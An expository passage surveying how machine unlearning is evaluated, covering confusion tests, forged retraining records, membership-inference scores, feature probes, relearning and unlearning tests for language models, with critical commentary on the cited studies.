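Confusion on the 1,000 photographs suggests that the model still remembers them, while confusion on new photographs shows that it still makes the general mistake. The test counts only errors between the two chosen classes, so that overall damage to the model does not look like a failure to unlearn. A ten-class model that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time, but it mistakes a cat for a dog only 10% of the time.

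The evaluator planted the confusion, so its source is known. A model trained only on the retain set would have seen correct labels, so confusion well above the usual level for cats and dogs must come from the forget set. Goel and colleagues consider this test fairer than requiring the model to match one particular retrained model. An untrained network, for example, contains no information about the forget set, but its outputs differ greatly from a retrained model's.

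They also prove that two models can be close on common measures and far apart on others. For a specially constructed data distribution, two simple networks can have nearly identical weights and test errors within one percentage point of each other, yet their error rates on adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) can differ by 98 points. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, not that unlearning tends to produce them.

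In their experiments, the confusion test exposed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. Methods that changed only the final layer removed little of the planted effect, and methods that did not use the retain set also fell short. One reason is that an unlearning method may need to teach the model something. If half of the cat and dog labels are swapped, the original model can hardly tell new cats from new dogs. A retrained model can, so the unlearned model must improve at the task to match it.

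In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and co-authors added training examples designed to corrupt the model's behaviour, then used unlearning methods to delete them. The methods generally did not undo the damage.

If a planted effect survives, the method has failed on that forget set. If the effect disappears, the method has removed one strong, artificial signal but may have left weaker natural ones. Sun and colleagues add that defences against poisoned data can also suppress such effects without unlearning anything. The evaluator must plant the effect before training, so the company couldn't use this test on a model it has already trained.

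### The same weights with or without a photograph

Even a perfect attack could not prove that the company stopped using a photograph. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training could have produced the same weights with or without the photograph, so no one can prove from the final model that the company stopped using it.

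Networks usually learn in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of photographs, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Suppose four photographs would change a certain weight by 2, 4, 4 and 6, and the owner of the photograph that would change it by 6 wants that photograph deleted. Four other photographs would change the weight by 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 4 for both batches, so the weight ends up the same whichever batch the program uses.

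A dishonest company could use such coincidences to fake a retraining record:

1. During the original training, it saves the weights after every step and a list of the photographs in each batch.
2. For each batch that contains the deleted photograph, it finds a replacement batch without it that would change the weights in nearly the same way.
3. It gives an auditor the saved weights and the edited list.

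The auditor repeats each step and gets the recorded weights, within a small tolerance for differences between computers. The record appears to show training without the photograph, but the company has not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

Larger batches make forging easier, because averages over many photographs vary less. Let σ² be the variance of the change from one photograph, summed over all the weights, and let b be the batch size. The chance that a batch's average change is more than ε from the overall mean is then at most s = σ²/(bε²). Two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. If the company has n replacement batches to choose from, the chance of forging a training run of m steps with an error of at most 2ε per step is at least

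[(1 − s)(1 − sⁿ)]^m.

This approaches 1 only when the batches are very large. With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1, ten replacement batches and 100 steps, the guaranteed success rate is at least 99% for batches of a million photographs but below 0.01% for batches of 1,000. Forging may succeed much more often than the guarantee, so Thudi and colleagues also tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They forged individual training steps by testing random batches and keeping the best. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were within about 0.000001 of the originals.

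#### Replies to the argument

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, dispute how well forging works. They found that current attacks do not reproduce the original changes closely enough to escape a careful verifier. Better forgeries may be possible, but an error of 0.000001 is small enough to escape detection only if honestly repeating a step also produces errors of about that size.

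The retraining criterion also compares distributions of models, so it is not refuted when two training runs happen to produce the same model. A fair die and a loaded one can both roll a six. Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that a company could choose its replacement batches so that the whole distribution matches. But a standard that requires ordinary random batches would rule this out, and they themselves suggest restricting the training process to exclude such cases.

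The argument is strongest as a claim about how the model was trained. If other photographs could have produced the same weights, the weights reveal little about the deleted one, and Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles a privacy guarantee. That may satisfy an owner worried about exposure, but it would not satisfy a regulator who wants proof that the company retrained without the photograph.

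Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable evidence a company can give is evidence of the algorithm it ran. Methods with mathematical guarantees need this evidence too, because the guarantee holds only if the company used the method. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a program ran as described. This would not be enough alone, since a company could forge the batches first and then run a verified computation on them. An auditor would also need to control where the data came from.

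*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, but replaces the unknown retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test on outputs. The paper proves that this condition, combined with a limit on the loss of usefulness, implies approximate unlearning. Meeting the condition still doesn't establish which data the company used.

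### A score that gives retraining a perfect result

Ordinary attack scores do not always give exact retraining the best value. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) fix this in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* with a game modelled on those cryptographers use to define security.

It works like the guessing game that Hayes and colleagues use, except that it covers every way of splitting a dataset into a retain set, a forget set F and an equally large test set T, and the attacker may see several photographs, all from F or all from T. For a split s, write p(F,s) for the probability that the attack answers "deleted" when the photographs come from F, and p(T,s) for the same probability when they come from T. The attack's advantage is

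Adv = |average over all splits s of [p(F,s) − p(T,s)]|,

and the score, called Unlearning Quality, is

Q = 1 − the largest advantage of any efficient attack.

Retraining always scores exactly 1 because a retrained model depends only on the retain set and, over all the splits, every photograph is in F as often as in T. If an attack tends to label easy photographs as deleted, it does so equally often for those in F and those in T, so the errors cancel.

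Testing every split is impossible, so Tu and colleagues use two in their SWAP test. The evaluator deletes group A and uses group B as new photographs, then starts again with the groups swapped. Suppose group A is easier, so that an attack on a retrained model labels 60% of A and 50% of B as "deleted", and a leaky unlearning method raises that rate by ten percentage points for whichever group it deletes.

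| Method | A deleted, B new | B deleted, A new | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 60 − 50 = 10 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 |
| Leaky method | 70 − 50 = 20 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 10 |

A single run would wrongly give the attack a ten-point advantage against retraining, while the swap gives zero. Two unrelated random splits would not work. Tu and colleagues prove that, for most such pairs, some attack has a 100% advantage against any method, including retraining, by exploiting which photographs fall in which set.

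The score also has a guaranteed minimum for methods that provably meet the retraining criterion:

Q ≥ (4 − 4δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the minimum is about 0.90. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the minimum falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Tu and colleagues tested the relationship on networks trained with differential privacy, with ε at 50 or more. The scores fell as ε rose, as expected, but the experiment couldn't check the minimum because it is below zero at those values of ε.

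#### What the score still depends on

The definition covers every efficient attack, but the experiments used only four kinds of simple attack. Apart from random error, a measured score can therefore be too high but not too low. The table shows results for ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy, including the researchers' own run of the interclass confusion test. Higher is better in both columns.

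| Method | Unlearning Quality | Confusion test |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.005 |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 0.081 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.888 | 0.174 |
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.975 |

A model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587, a score that Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks. The swap corrects for differences between groups of photographs but doesn't strengthen a weak attack.

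The results for Selective Synaptic Dampening show how much the choice of trace matters. The method comes fairly close to retraining on Unlearning Quality, but most of the planted confusion remains. The two tests use different forget sets, so the method may simply handle mislabelled images badly. A company that wants to remove mislabelled data should still trust the confusion test more.

Tu and colleagues criticise the confusion test because its scores do not fall steadily as privacy protection weakens, and because its ranking of methods changes with the level of protection. Both problems make it harder to use as a general-purpose score. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and without differential privacy the confusion test separates an unchanged model from a retrained one much more clearly.

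The SWAP test also requires training a second model with the groups exchanged, then applying unlearning to it. The test therefore evaluates an unlearning method, and the company couldn't use it to check a single finished model.

### Audits without an attack classifier

Two methods from 2026 avoid training an attack and compare whole groups of photographs instead. Neither needs shadow models or a retrained model.

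#### SMI: a mixture of trained and untrained

Like the designers of U-LiRA, Sun and colleagues object that deleted photographs may resemble neither training photographs nor new ones. Their method, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), looks at a network's features, the numbers it computes for each image. It assumes that the features of deleted photographs are distributed like a mixture:

deleted ≈ (1 − ρ) × trained + ρ × new.

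The score ρ is the share of the deleted photographs that looks new, so complete forgetting should give 100%. If one feature averages 10 on training photographs, 6 on new ones and 7 on deleted ones, then ρ = (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 75%. The basic version of SMI finds the ρ that best fits how the features vary together. A second version, SMI-M, compares the distributions in more detail using a kernel, a function that measures similarity between images.

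SMI-M's main results on exactly retrained models ranged from about 90% to 94%. The correct answer was 100%, so a score of 90% doesn't show that a tenth of the data remains. In one test on CIFAR-100, SMI-M gave 89.8% for retraining, 76.3% for SCRUB, 63.0% for fine-tuning and 32.5% for Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights. The order is plausible, but no independent measure of forgetting confirms it.

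The mixture assumption fails when a method over-forgets. If the feature in the example averaged 2 on deleted photographs, the formula would give 200%. SMI limits ρ to between 0 and 100%, so it would report complete forgetting for photographs that an attacker could easily pick out. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold and describe a deliberately forged case in which ρ was far above the valid range. They suggest treating such values as a warning, which works only if the auditor also calculates ρ without the limit.

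This problem is hard to reconcile with their case against attacks. If unlearning puts photographs somewhere that neither training photographs nor new ones occupy, no mixture of the two can describe them. Their theorem is also weaker than they suggest. It gives an upper limit on an attack's error. That limit rises when the deleted photographs differ from those used to train the attack, which allows larger errors but does not prove that they occur.

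SMI also needs access to the network's features and at least 20 deleted photographs per class. It would suit the company's batch of 1,000 but not one person's request to delete a single photograph.

#### Testing whether a subset leaves a shared trace

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, start from the idea that photographs used in training shape the same weights, so the network's outputs on them should be statistically related. Their test, Split-half Dependence Evaluation, works as follows:

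1. The auditor splits a group of deleted photographs into two halves and runs both through the network.
2. The auditor calculates the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between two sets of numbers, for the two halves. Shuffling one half 200 times gives 200 values.
3. The auditor does the same for a group known to be in the training data and a group known to be new.
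4. If the values for the deleted group are closer to those for the new group, the test classifies the deleted group as untrained.

Zhang and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 and tested 100 groups of 1,000 deleted images for each method. The Unroll method is meant to reverse the training steps for the deleted data.

| Method | Accuracy on deleted images | Attack success rate | Groups classified as untrained |
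|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

A confidence attack had almost the same success rate on all four models, so an auditor who relied on it would have accepted Unroll. But the split-half test classified almost all of Unroll's groups as training data.

The good result for random labels may be misleading, because Golatkar and colleagues found that this method can make deleted images conspicuous. A test that only checks whether a group of photographs is closer to those the model was trained on or to new ones can miss such side effects.

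It is also doubtful that the test measures dependence. The photographs in the two halves have no natural pairing, so pairing them is like the random shuffling statisticians use to find what values HSIC gives when there is no dependence. After shuffling, its average depends on how spread out the outputs are within each half. The test may therefore detect that networks spread out their outputs differently on training data. That would still be useful evidence, but it would not show a shared trace. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't settle this. It removes several terms because the halves are independent once the weights are fixed, but the same reasoning would also remove the term that is supposed to reveal training.

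The test needs large groups and suitable reference photographs. When Zhang and colleagues deleted 5% of CIFAR-10 by retraining a ResNet-18, the test's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.87 with groups of 400 and 0.97 with groups of 1,000. On a smaller network, the scores were 0.69 and 0.79. In one setting, the reference groups did not differ as expected, so the test could not give a result. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the test may not distinguish unlearning from general damage to the network.

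### How European regulators treat attack tests

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered attack tests in its Opinion 28/2024 on when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The question is similar to the one in unlearning, because a company that claims a model is anonymous has to show that people's data cannot be recovered from it. However, the opinion does not set a standard for unlearning.

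The Board treats resistance to membership inference as one piece of evidence among several. It lists the attack alongside attempts to infer personal attributes, extract or reconstruct training data, and make the model repeat that data, and notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities should also look at how the developer selected and prepared the data, how it trained the model, and what documentation it kept. A failed attack could therefore support the case of the company with 1,000 deletion requests, but the company would also need records of what it did with the photographs.

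## Information that remains behind the outputs

The ZRF score and most membership inference attacks use only a model's final outputs, but most of a network's computation happens before the final layer. In ResNet-18, a long series of layers turns each photograph into 512 numbers, called its features. The final layer then computes ten class scores, each a weighted sum of the features with its own weights.

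Suppose a small network has two features. A typical cat photograph has features 4 and 1, and a typical dog photograph has 1 and 4. The cat score is the first feature and the dog score is the second, so the network classifies both correctly. An unlearning method then changes the first feature's weight in the cat score from 1 to −1. The cat photograph scores −4 for cat and 1 for dog, so the network labels it a dog. The network never labels a photograph "cat" again, but the first feature still separates cats from dogs as well as before.

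A linear probe can detect information about a deleted class that remains behind a model's outputs. The evaluator replaces the model's last layer with a new one, freezes the other layers, and trains the new layer on labelled photographs of every class, including the deleted one. If the probe recognises the deleted class, the features from the frozen layers still distinguish it.

Gao and colleagues found that real methods behave much like the example. In a well-trained network, the features of each class cluster around an average, and the final layer's weights for that class point towards it. After unlearning, this was still true of the retained classes, but the deleted class's weights no longer pointed towards its average. When they used random labels to delete aeroplanes from a CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on aeroplanes fell to zero within the first few training steps, while a probe's accuracy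 hardly changed throughout.

A model's outputs can match a retrained model's perfectly while its features still contain information about the deleted photographs. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves this by starting from a retrained model and shifting the features of the deleted photographs in a direction that doesn't affect the final layer's scores. With 512 features and ten scores, at least 502 independent directions have this property. Any output test on the training photographs would give the same result for the altered model as for the retrained one, yet a probe of the features could pick out the deleted photographs. The construction is artificial, so it doesn't show how often unlearning methods produce such a mismatch.

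### Changing only the final layer

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, tested whether changing only the last layer can satisfy other common measures in addition to accuracy on the deleted class. They froze the inner layers of a ResNet-18 and trained only its final layer to copy the original model's outputs, with the probability of the deleted class set to zero. The table compares this method with fine-tuning, random labels, gradient ascent, the sparsity method and SalUn for deleting one CIFAR-10 class.

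| Measure | Retrained | Final layer only | Five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the deleted class | 0% | 0% | 0% to 0.07% |
| Test accuracy | 95.6% | 95.2% | 93.1% to 95.7% |
| Membership attack success on deleted images | 10.6% | 2.1% | 0% to 25.4% |
| JS divergence from the retrained model | 0 | 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.79 |
| Running time | 155 minutes | 6 seconds | 3 to 6 minutes |

The final-layer method came closest of the six to the retrained model on the membership attack and second closest on JS divergence, but neither match is good in absolute terms. If the divergence is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, all six models are far from the retrained one. In a longer comparison, three further methods came closer than the final-layer one on the attack. The experiment shows that these measures can rank a six-second edit above methods that change the whole network, but not that the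 edit matches retraining.

The same approach did even better on random deletions. After Jeon and colleagues deleted 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate was 77.5%, compared with 75.1% for the retrained model. Only one of the ten other methods came closer to the retrained model's rate.

### The information difference index

Jeon and colleagues propose a score for the inner layers based on mutual information, which here measures how much knowing a layer's features reduces uncertainty about whether a photograph belongs to the forget set. If the forget set is one of ten equally large classes, that uncertainty is about 0.47 bits before the features are known. The mutual information therefore ranges from zero, when the features carry no information about membership, to about 0.47 bits, when they fully determine it.

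Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real network, so the evaluator estimates it. For each layer under test, the evaluator freezes the network up to that point, resets the later layers to random weights, and trains them to tell forget-set photographs from the rest. The better the retrained layers do this, the higher the estimate.

Write I(unlearned), I(retrained) and I(original) for the estimates at one layer. The information difference index (IDI) adds up the differences over the layers:

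IDI = sum of [I(unlearned) − I(retrained)] / sum of [I(original) − I(retrained)].

Suppose the estimates at two layers are 0.45 and 0.43 for the original model, 0.41 and 0.33 for the retrained model, and 0.44 and 0.40 for the unlearned one. The index is (0.03 + 0.07)/(0.04 + 0.10) ≈ 0.71, so the unlearned model has lost about 29% of the information that retraining would have removed. An index of 1 means it has lost none of that information, and a negative index means it has lost more than retraining would remove.

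The final-layer method scores exactly 1 because it leaves the original model's inner layers unchanged. When one CIFAR-10 class was deleted, the incompetent-teacher method scored 1.01, SalUn 0.94, random labels 0.83 and SCRUB −0.06. An untrained network scored −1.28, which is another reason not to use one as a model of forgetting.

A second experiment supports the high scores. Jeon and colleagues gave every network a new final layer and trained it on a random 2% of the training data. Accuracy on new photographs of the deleted class was at most 41% for the retrained network but over 82% for the incompetent-teacher, SalUn and random-label networks.

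An index of 0 does not prove that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, although Jeon and colleagues treat it as proof. A surplus of information at one layer can cancel a deficit at another, and two networks can hold the same amount of information in very different features. A method's index also depends on the task. SCRUB's rose from −0.06 to 0.52 when the task changed from forgetting one CIFAR-10 class to forgetting five ImageNet classes, while fine-tuning's fell from 0.67 to 0.10.

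### Probes need a retrained model for comparison

As with relearning, high probe accuracy proves little without the same test on a retrained model, because features learned from other classes carry over to the deleted ones. Gao and colleagues report probe accuracy for both unlearned and retrained models. The table gives their results on the deleted classes, in per cent, with the range for five unlearning methods (NegGrad+, random labels, SalUn, SCRUB and UNSIR).

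| Deleted classes | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0 | 77.4 | 67.1 to 92.6 |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0 | 85.2 | 67.2 to 79.0 |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 to 72.7 |
| 20 of 200 (TinyImageNet) | 66.1 | 30.4 | 54.7 to 61.1 |

After SalUn deleted one CIFAR-10 class, the network never gave the right answer for that class, but a probe on the network recovered 92.6% accuracy on it. A probe on a network retrained without the class reached 77.4%, so only the 15-point difference is evidence that SalUn left information behind. For SCRUB and NegGrad+, the probe did no better than it did on the retrained network.

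When one class of CIFAR-100 is deleted, the retrained network's features separate that class better than those of the original network or any unlearned network, so the experiment gives no evidence that information about the class remains. The evidence is strongest for TinyImageNet, where the features from all five unlearning methods separate the deleted classes better than the retrained network's by at least 24 points. Deleting 20 classes probably leaves fewer similar classes from which the retrained network could learn features that also separate the deleted ones.

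Gao and colleagues acknowledge that features carry over, but they judge methods mainly by how low the probe accuracy is, and they count accuracy below the retrained network's as an improvement. Their technique, which ties each class's final-layer weights to its average features, lowered UNSIR's probe accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, which is over-forgetting under the retraining criterion.

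*Erased, but Not Gone* also uses a retrained network as a control. With aeroplanes as the deleted class, a probe scored 45.1% on the retrained network and almost the same, 46.0%, after SCRUB. It scored well above the control after Selective Synaptic Dampening (70.2%) and after POUR-P (83.4%), a method that alters the features directly.

The retrained networks scored 77.4% in one study and 45.1% in the other, although both studies used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The probes were trained differently, and *Erased, but Not Gone* tested only one class and started its networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100. Therefore, no fixed probe accuracy counts as forgetting, and an evaluator has to run the control in the same setting.

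### Restoring a class without its data

A probe trained on real cats might teach the network to recognise cats rather than reveal that it still could. Dehghani and colleagues tried to rule this out in September 2026 with an audit that uses only the unlearned model and the name of the deleted class:

1. The auditor draws random lists of numbers from a bell curve and gives them to the final layer as if they were features.
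2. For each remaining class, the auditor keeps the lists that the final layer assigns to it most confidently, labelled with that class.
3. The auditor also keeps the lists it assigns least confidently, and labels them as the deleted class.
4. The auditor trains the final layer on these artificial examples and tests it on real photographs.

The third step relies on Dehghani and colleagues' observation that unlearned models tend to be less confident about photographs of the deleted class. The artificial examples don't have to look like real features. The researchers show that, to a good approximation, a training step on these examples helps if their average points in broadly the same direction as the average of the real features.

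They deleted each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a ResNet-18. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new photographs of the deleted class. DELETE is the method of Zhou and colleagues.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Lowest and highest class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.2 and 54.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 23.1 | 11.0 and 32.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 and 47.1 |
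| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 69.1 and 89.4 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 89.0 and 97.7 |
| Incompetent teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 76.9 and 99.8 |

The audit reduced average accuracy on the other classes by two to five points. It recovered about a third of the photographs even from the retrained networks, so an audit that avoids real data still needs a control. But for the last three methods, even the least recoverable class was recovered better than any class from a retrained network. These results also agree with Gao and colleagues' probes, in which SalUn scored above the retrained network, SCRUB about the same and NegGrad+ below.

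The evidence is much weaker on TinyImageNet. The retrained networks recovered 39.4% on average, and eight of the ten unlearning methods recovered less. The paper's main table still shows a positive excess over retraining for all ten, because Dehghani and colleagues report the largest excess among the ten classes they tested. With only 50 test photographs per class, a second set of retrained networks would probably show a positive maximum too. The averages are safer evidence of how a method usually behaves.

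### Comparing the features as a whole

Other studies compare how two networks organise photographs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the features of every pair of photographs are in one network, then compares this pattern of similarities with the pattern in the other network. The score is 1 if the patterns match and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used each of nine methods to delete 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50. Every unlearned network's representations were more similar to the original network's than to a retrained network's, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). They conclude that many methods change little besides the final layer.

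This comparison lacks an important control. An unlearned network starts from the original's weights, so it would tend to resemble the original more than a network with a different random start would, whatever it had forgotten. On three other image collections, the original was 82% to 90% similar to the retrained network. Networks unlearned by pseudo-labelling, which trains the network to give each deleted photograph its most likely remaining class, were 85% to 92% similar. Kim and colleagues don't report how similar two retrained networks are to each other, so 92% could be the highest similarity achievable.

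Another of their tests does support the claim that information remains. They used each network's features to identify 200 species of bird, giving each photograph the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 43.4% with the original network's features, 36.9% with the retrained network's and 43.3% with the pseudo-labelled network's. Training on the deleted classes had evidently improved bird identification, and the unlearning method left that improvement in place.

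Deleting the ImageNet classes most similar to those in another collection made the task harder, because fewer close substitutes remained and the original and retrained networks differed more. As the number of deleted classes rose from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling kept its high scores on output accuracy, but its features matched the retrained network's less and less.

*Erased, but Not Gone* supplies the missing control by retraining ten networks with different random seeds, which took about an hour on one GPU. On the deleted class, the average CKA between retrained networks was 0.80. Their average CKA with a network unlearned by Selective Synaptic Dampening was 0.60, compared with 0.52 for SCRUB and 0.58 for the original network. Another retrained network stayed within the retrained networks' normal range on five of six measures and was inconclusive on the sixth. Networks from all seven unlearning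 methods fell outside that range on at least four measures. However, if all the networks started from the same CIFAR-100 weights, the retrained ones may be unusually similar, which would make the normal range too narrow.

A model's features can also differ from a retrained network's without retaining information about the deleted data. SCRUB's features were further from the retrained networks' than the original network's were, but the probe detected hardly any extra information about aeroplanes in them. On retained photographs, SCRUB had shifted the average features 4.6 times as far as retraining would, and partly in the opposite direction. The difference looks more like a side effect of unlearning than remaining information about the deleted class.

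The paper argues that the mismatch is structured because it is concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the features. It compares this direction with random directions and with the directions between pairs of retrained networks. Only POUR-P and the related method POUR-D show the concentration clearly in both comparisons. The other five methods show a weaker pattern or general disruption.

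Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole classes. The company couldn't use a probe for cats to check whether the model had forgotten its 1,000 scattered photographs, since the model should still recognise cats. Kim and colleagues consider CKA too coarse to detect the removal of one photograph. Access to the inner layers doesn't make a weak attack effective. When Jeon and colleagues ran a membership attack on inner features after deleting a CIFAR-100 class, its success rate was 53.1% on the original network and 52.9% on the retrained one.

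### If users can reach only the outputs

If the company keeps its classifier on its own servers and returns only class probabilities, an attacker sees only outputs, and a strong output test such as U-LiRA measures the relevant risk. A trace in the features that never affects an output can't expose anyone in this situation. *Erased, but Not Gone* accepts that output tests remain useful here, and they are enough as long as they cover the inputs an attacker might try. A test that used only exact copies of the deleted photographs, for example, could be passed by a filter that recognises only those copies.

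The reply no longer works once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then train a probe, or run Dehghani and colleagues' audit without any photographs. In face recognition, where each class may be one person, restoring a class lets the network recognise someone who asked for deletion. Even retrained networks can relearn a class, so perfect unlearning would offer only limited protection, and an unlearned network that retains more information about the class than a retrained one offers less.

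It also fails if customers can fine-tune the model on their own examples, even if they never see the weights. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, further training on five deleted photographs often restored a network's ability to recognize the class. The table shows how many passes each network needed to classify 90% of new photographs of the class correctly, and its accuracy on the other classes at that point.

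| Model | Runs that succeeded | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44 to 48 | 36% to 58% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 3 of 3 | 25 to 35 | 79% to 83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15 to 16 | 77% to 78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4 to 5 | 0% |

Networks treated with Selective Synaptic Dampening or POUR-D relearned the class faster than any retrained network and with less damage, although three runs per method is a small sample. SCRUB's quick recovery is misleading, because the network got no correct answers on the other classes and had probably begun to label everything an aeroplane.

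The same problem arises inside the company when it reuses the old network's features. A bird classifier or an image search tool built on the inner layers has its own final layer or none at all. If the company unlearned by changing only the old network's final layer, these products would work exactly as if nobody had asked for a deletion.

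## Applying the two scores to language models

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to delete 1,000 articles from a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in an article, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. An image classifier with ten classes gives an evaluator ten probabilities per photograph, but a language model gives several hundred lists of probabilities per article, each thousands of times longer.

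Developers can rarely retrain a large language model from scratch, so researchers usually run their tests on fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a small collection of texts. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of unlearning tests, uses BBC news articles that appeared after the release of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. The original model is LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on a forget set and a retain set of these articles. The retrained model is LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on the retain set alone, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. But fine-tuning repeats a few texts many times at the end of training, while in pretraining, the long first stage, an article may appear only once or twice among billions of other texts.

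Facts also recur across documents. If the newspaper reported an election result, so did hundreds of other websites, and a model retrained without the newspaper's articles would still answer correctly when asked who won. In MUSE, the retrained model scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about the deleted news articles, compared with 63.9 for the original. The score (ROUGE) measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer, so some of the 33.1 is probably chance overlap, but zero is still the wrong target for a model meant to forget the articles.

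### Random words are a poor target

An evaluator could calculate a ZRF score for text by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with an untrained network's at every position. The table shows the formula's results for a 32,000-token vocabulary, using natural logarithms and an untrained network that assigns every token the same probability.

| Tested model's next-token probabilities | ZRF |
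|---|---|
| All on one token | 0.307 |
| Spread evenly over 100 tokens | 0.317 |
| Spread evenly over 1,000 tokens | 0.377 |
| Spread evenly over all 32,000 tokens | 1.000 |

A model that has memorised an article assigns almost all the probability to one token at each position. A retrained model spreads the probability more widely, but at most positions still over only a small part of the vocabulary. Both would score about 0.31, so perfect removal would hardly change the score.

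To score much higher, the model would have to assign about equal probability to thousands of tokens, and text generated that way is gibberish. A model that had never seen the article would continue it in fluent English but with the wrong details. An outsider could therefore use the gibberish to identify which articles the developer had deleted.

#### Two teachers for a language model

Savelli, Munis and colleagues (2025), in *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, adapted Chundawat and colleagues' two-teacher method for a competition on unlearning text. The texts included invented stories, invented biographies with fake phone numbers, and real documents from the training data of OLMo-1B, a small open model. The student learned to match the competent teacher's next-token probabilities on the retain set and an incompetent teacher's on the forget set. The researchers tried two incompetent teachers.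 One produced random, uninformative probabilities, and the other was OLMo-1B before fine-tuning on the competition's texts.

They judged the results by membership inference, not ZRF. The score is 1 − 2 × |attack accuracy − 0.5|, which is 1 if the attack does no better than guessing. The table also shows how well each model reproduced the retain set and how accurately it answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 0.25. All scores run from 0 to 1.

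| Model | Membership score | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.991 | 0.265 |
| Random teacher | 0.984 | 0.000 | 0.234 |
| Earlier model as teacher | 0.462 | 0.060 | 0.255 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.885 | 0.029 | 0.229 |

Savelli and colleagues take the 0.984 to suggest that the model's knowledge of the forget set "has been entirely erased". But the same model could not reproduce anything from the retain set either. An attack can't distinguish deleted texts from new ones if the model treats both as noise, just as it can't distinguish deleted photographs from new ones if a classifier gives the same answer to every photograph.

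The random-teacher model also had the best overall score of the methods compared, 0.406. This is the average of its membership score, its MMLU score and a zero, so it came first mainly because of membership inference, even though it had lost the whole retain set.

The earlier model is a more sensible teacher because it can write English and was never trained on the invented stories and biographies. Using it hardly protected the retain set in this experiment, so the choice of teacher can't explain all the damage.

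#### JensUn trains the model towards a fixed reply

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the JS divergence to train a model rather than to score it. Its method, JensUn, moves the model's output on each forget-set question towards a fixed reply such as "No idea" and keeps its outputs on the retain set close to the original model's.

The JS divergence was chosen because it has an upper limit. Suppose the model gives the first word of the reply, "No", a probability of one in a thousand. With natural logarithms, the JS divergence from the target is 0.689, and the KL divergence from the target to the model is 6.9. If the probability is one in a million, the JS divergence is 0.693, its limit to three decimal places, while the KL divergence doubles to 13.8. The limit stops a few questions from dominating the training. Gradient ascent has no such limit, so it can keep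 raising the loss on the forget set until the model breaks down.

A model that had learned the reply perfectly would give "No" a probability of 1, so its ZRF score at that position would be about 0.31. Anyone who read a low ZRF score as a failure to forget would conclude that JensUn had not made the model forget anything.

Singh and colleagues judge forgetting by whether the model can still answer questions. They reword each question 15 times and ask each version both on its own and after a few unrelated questions with their answers. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B answered at least one version correctly for 76 of 100 little-known historical facts. After unlearning with JensUn, it did so for none of them, and its accuracy on MMLU was almost unchanged.

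They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on unrelated data. This brought back 27% of the facts after 200 steps of unlearning, so some of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. After 2,000 steps of unlearning, it brought back only 8%.

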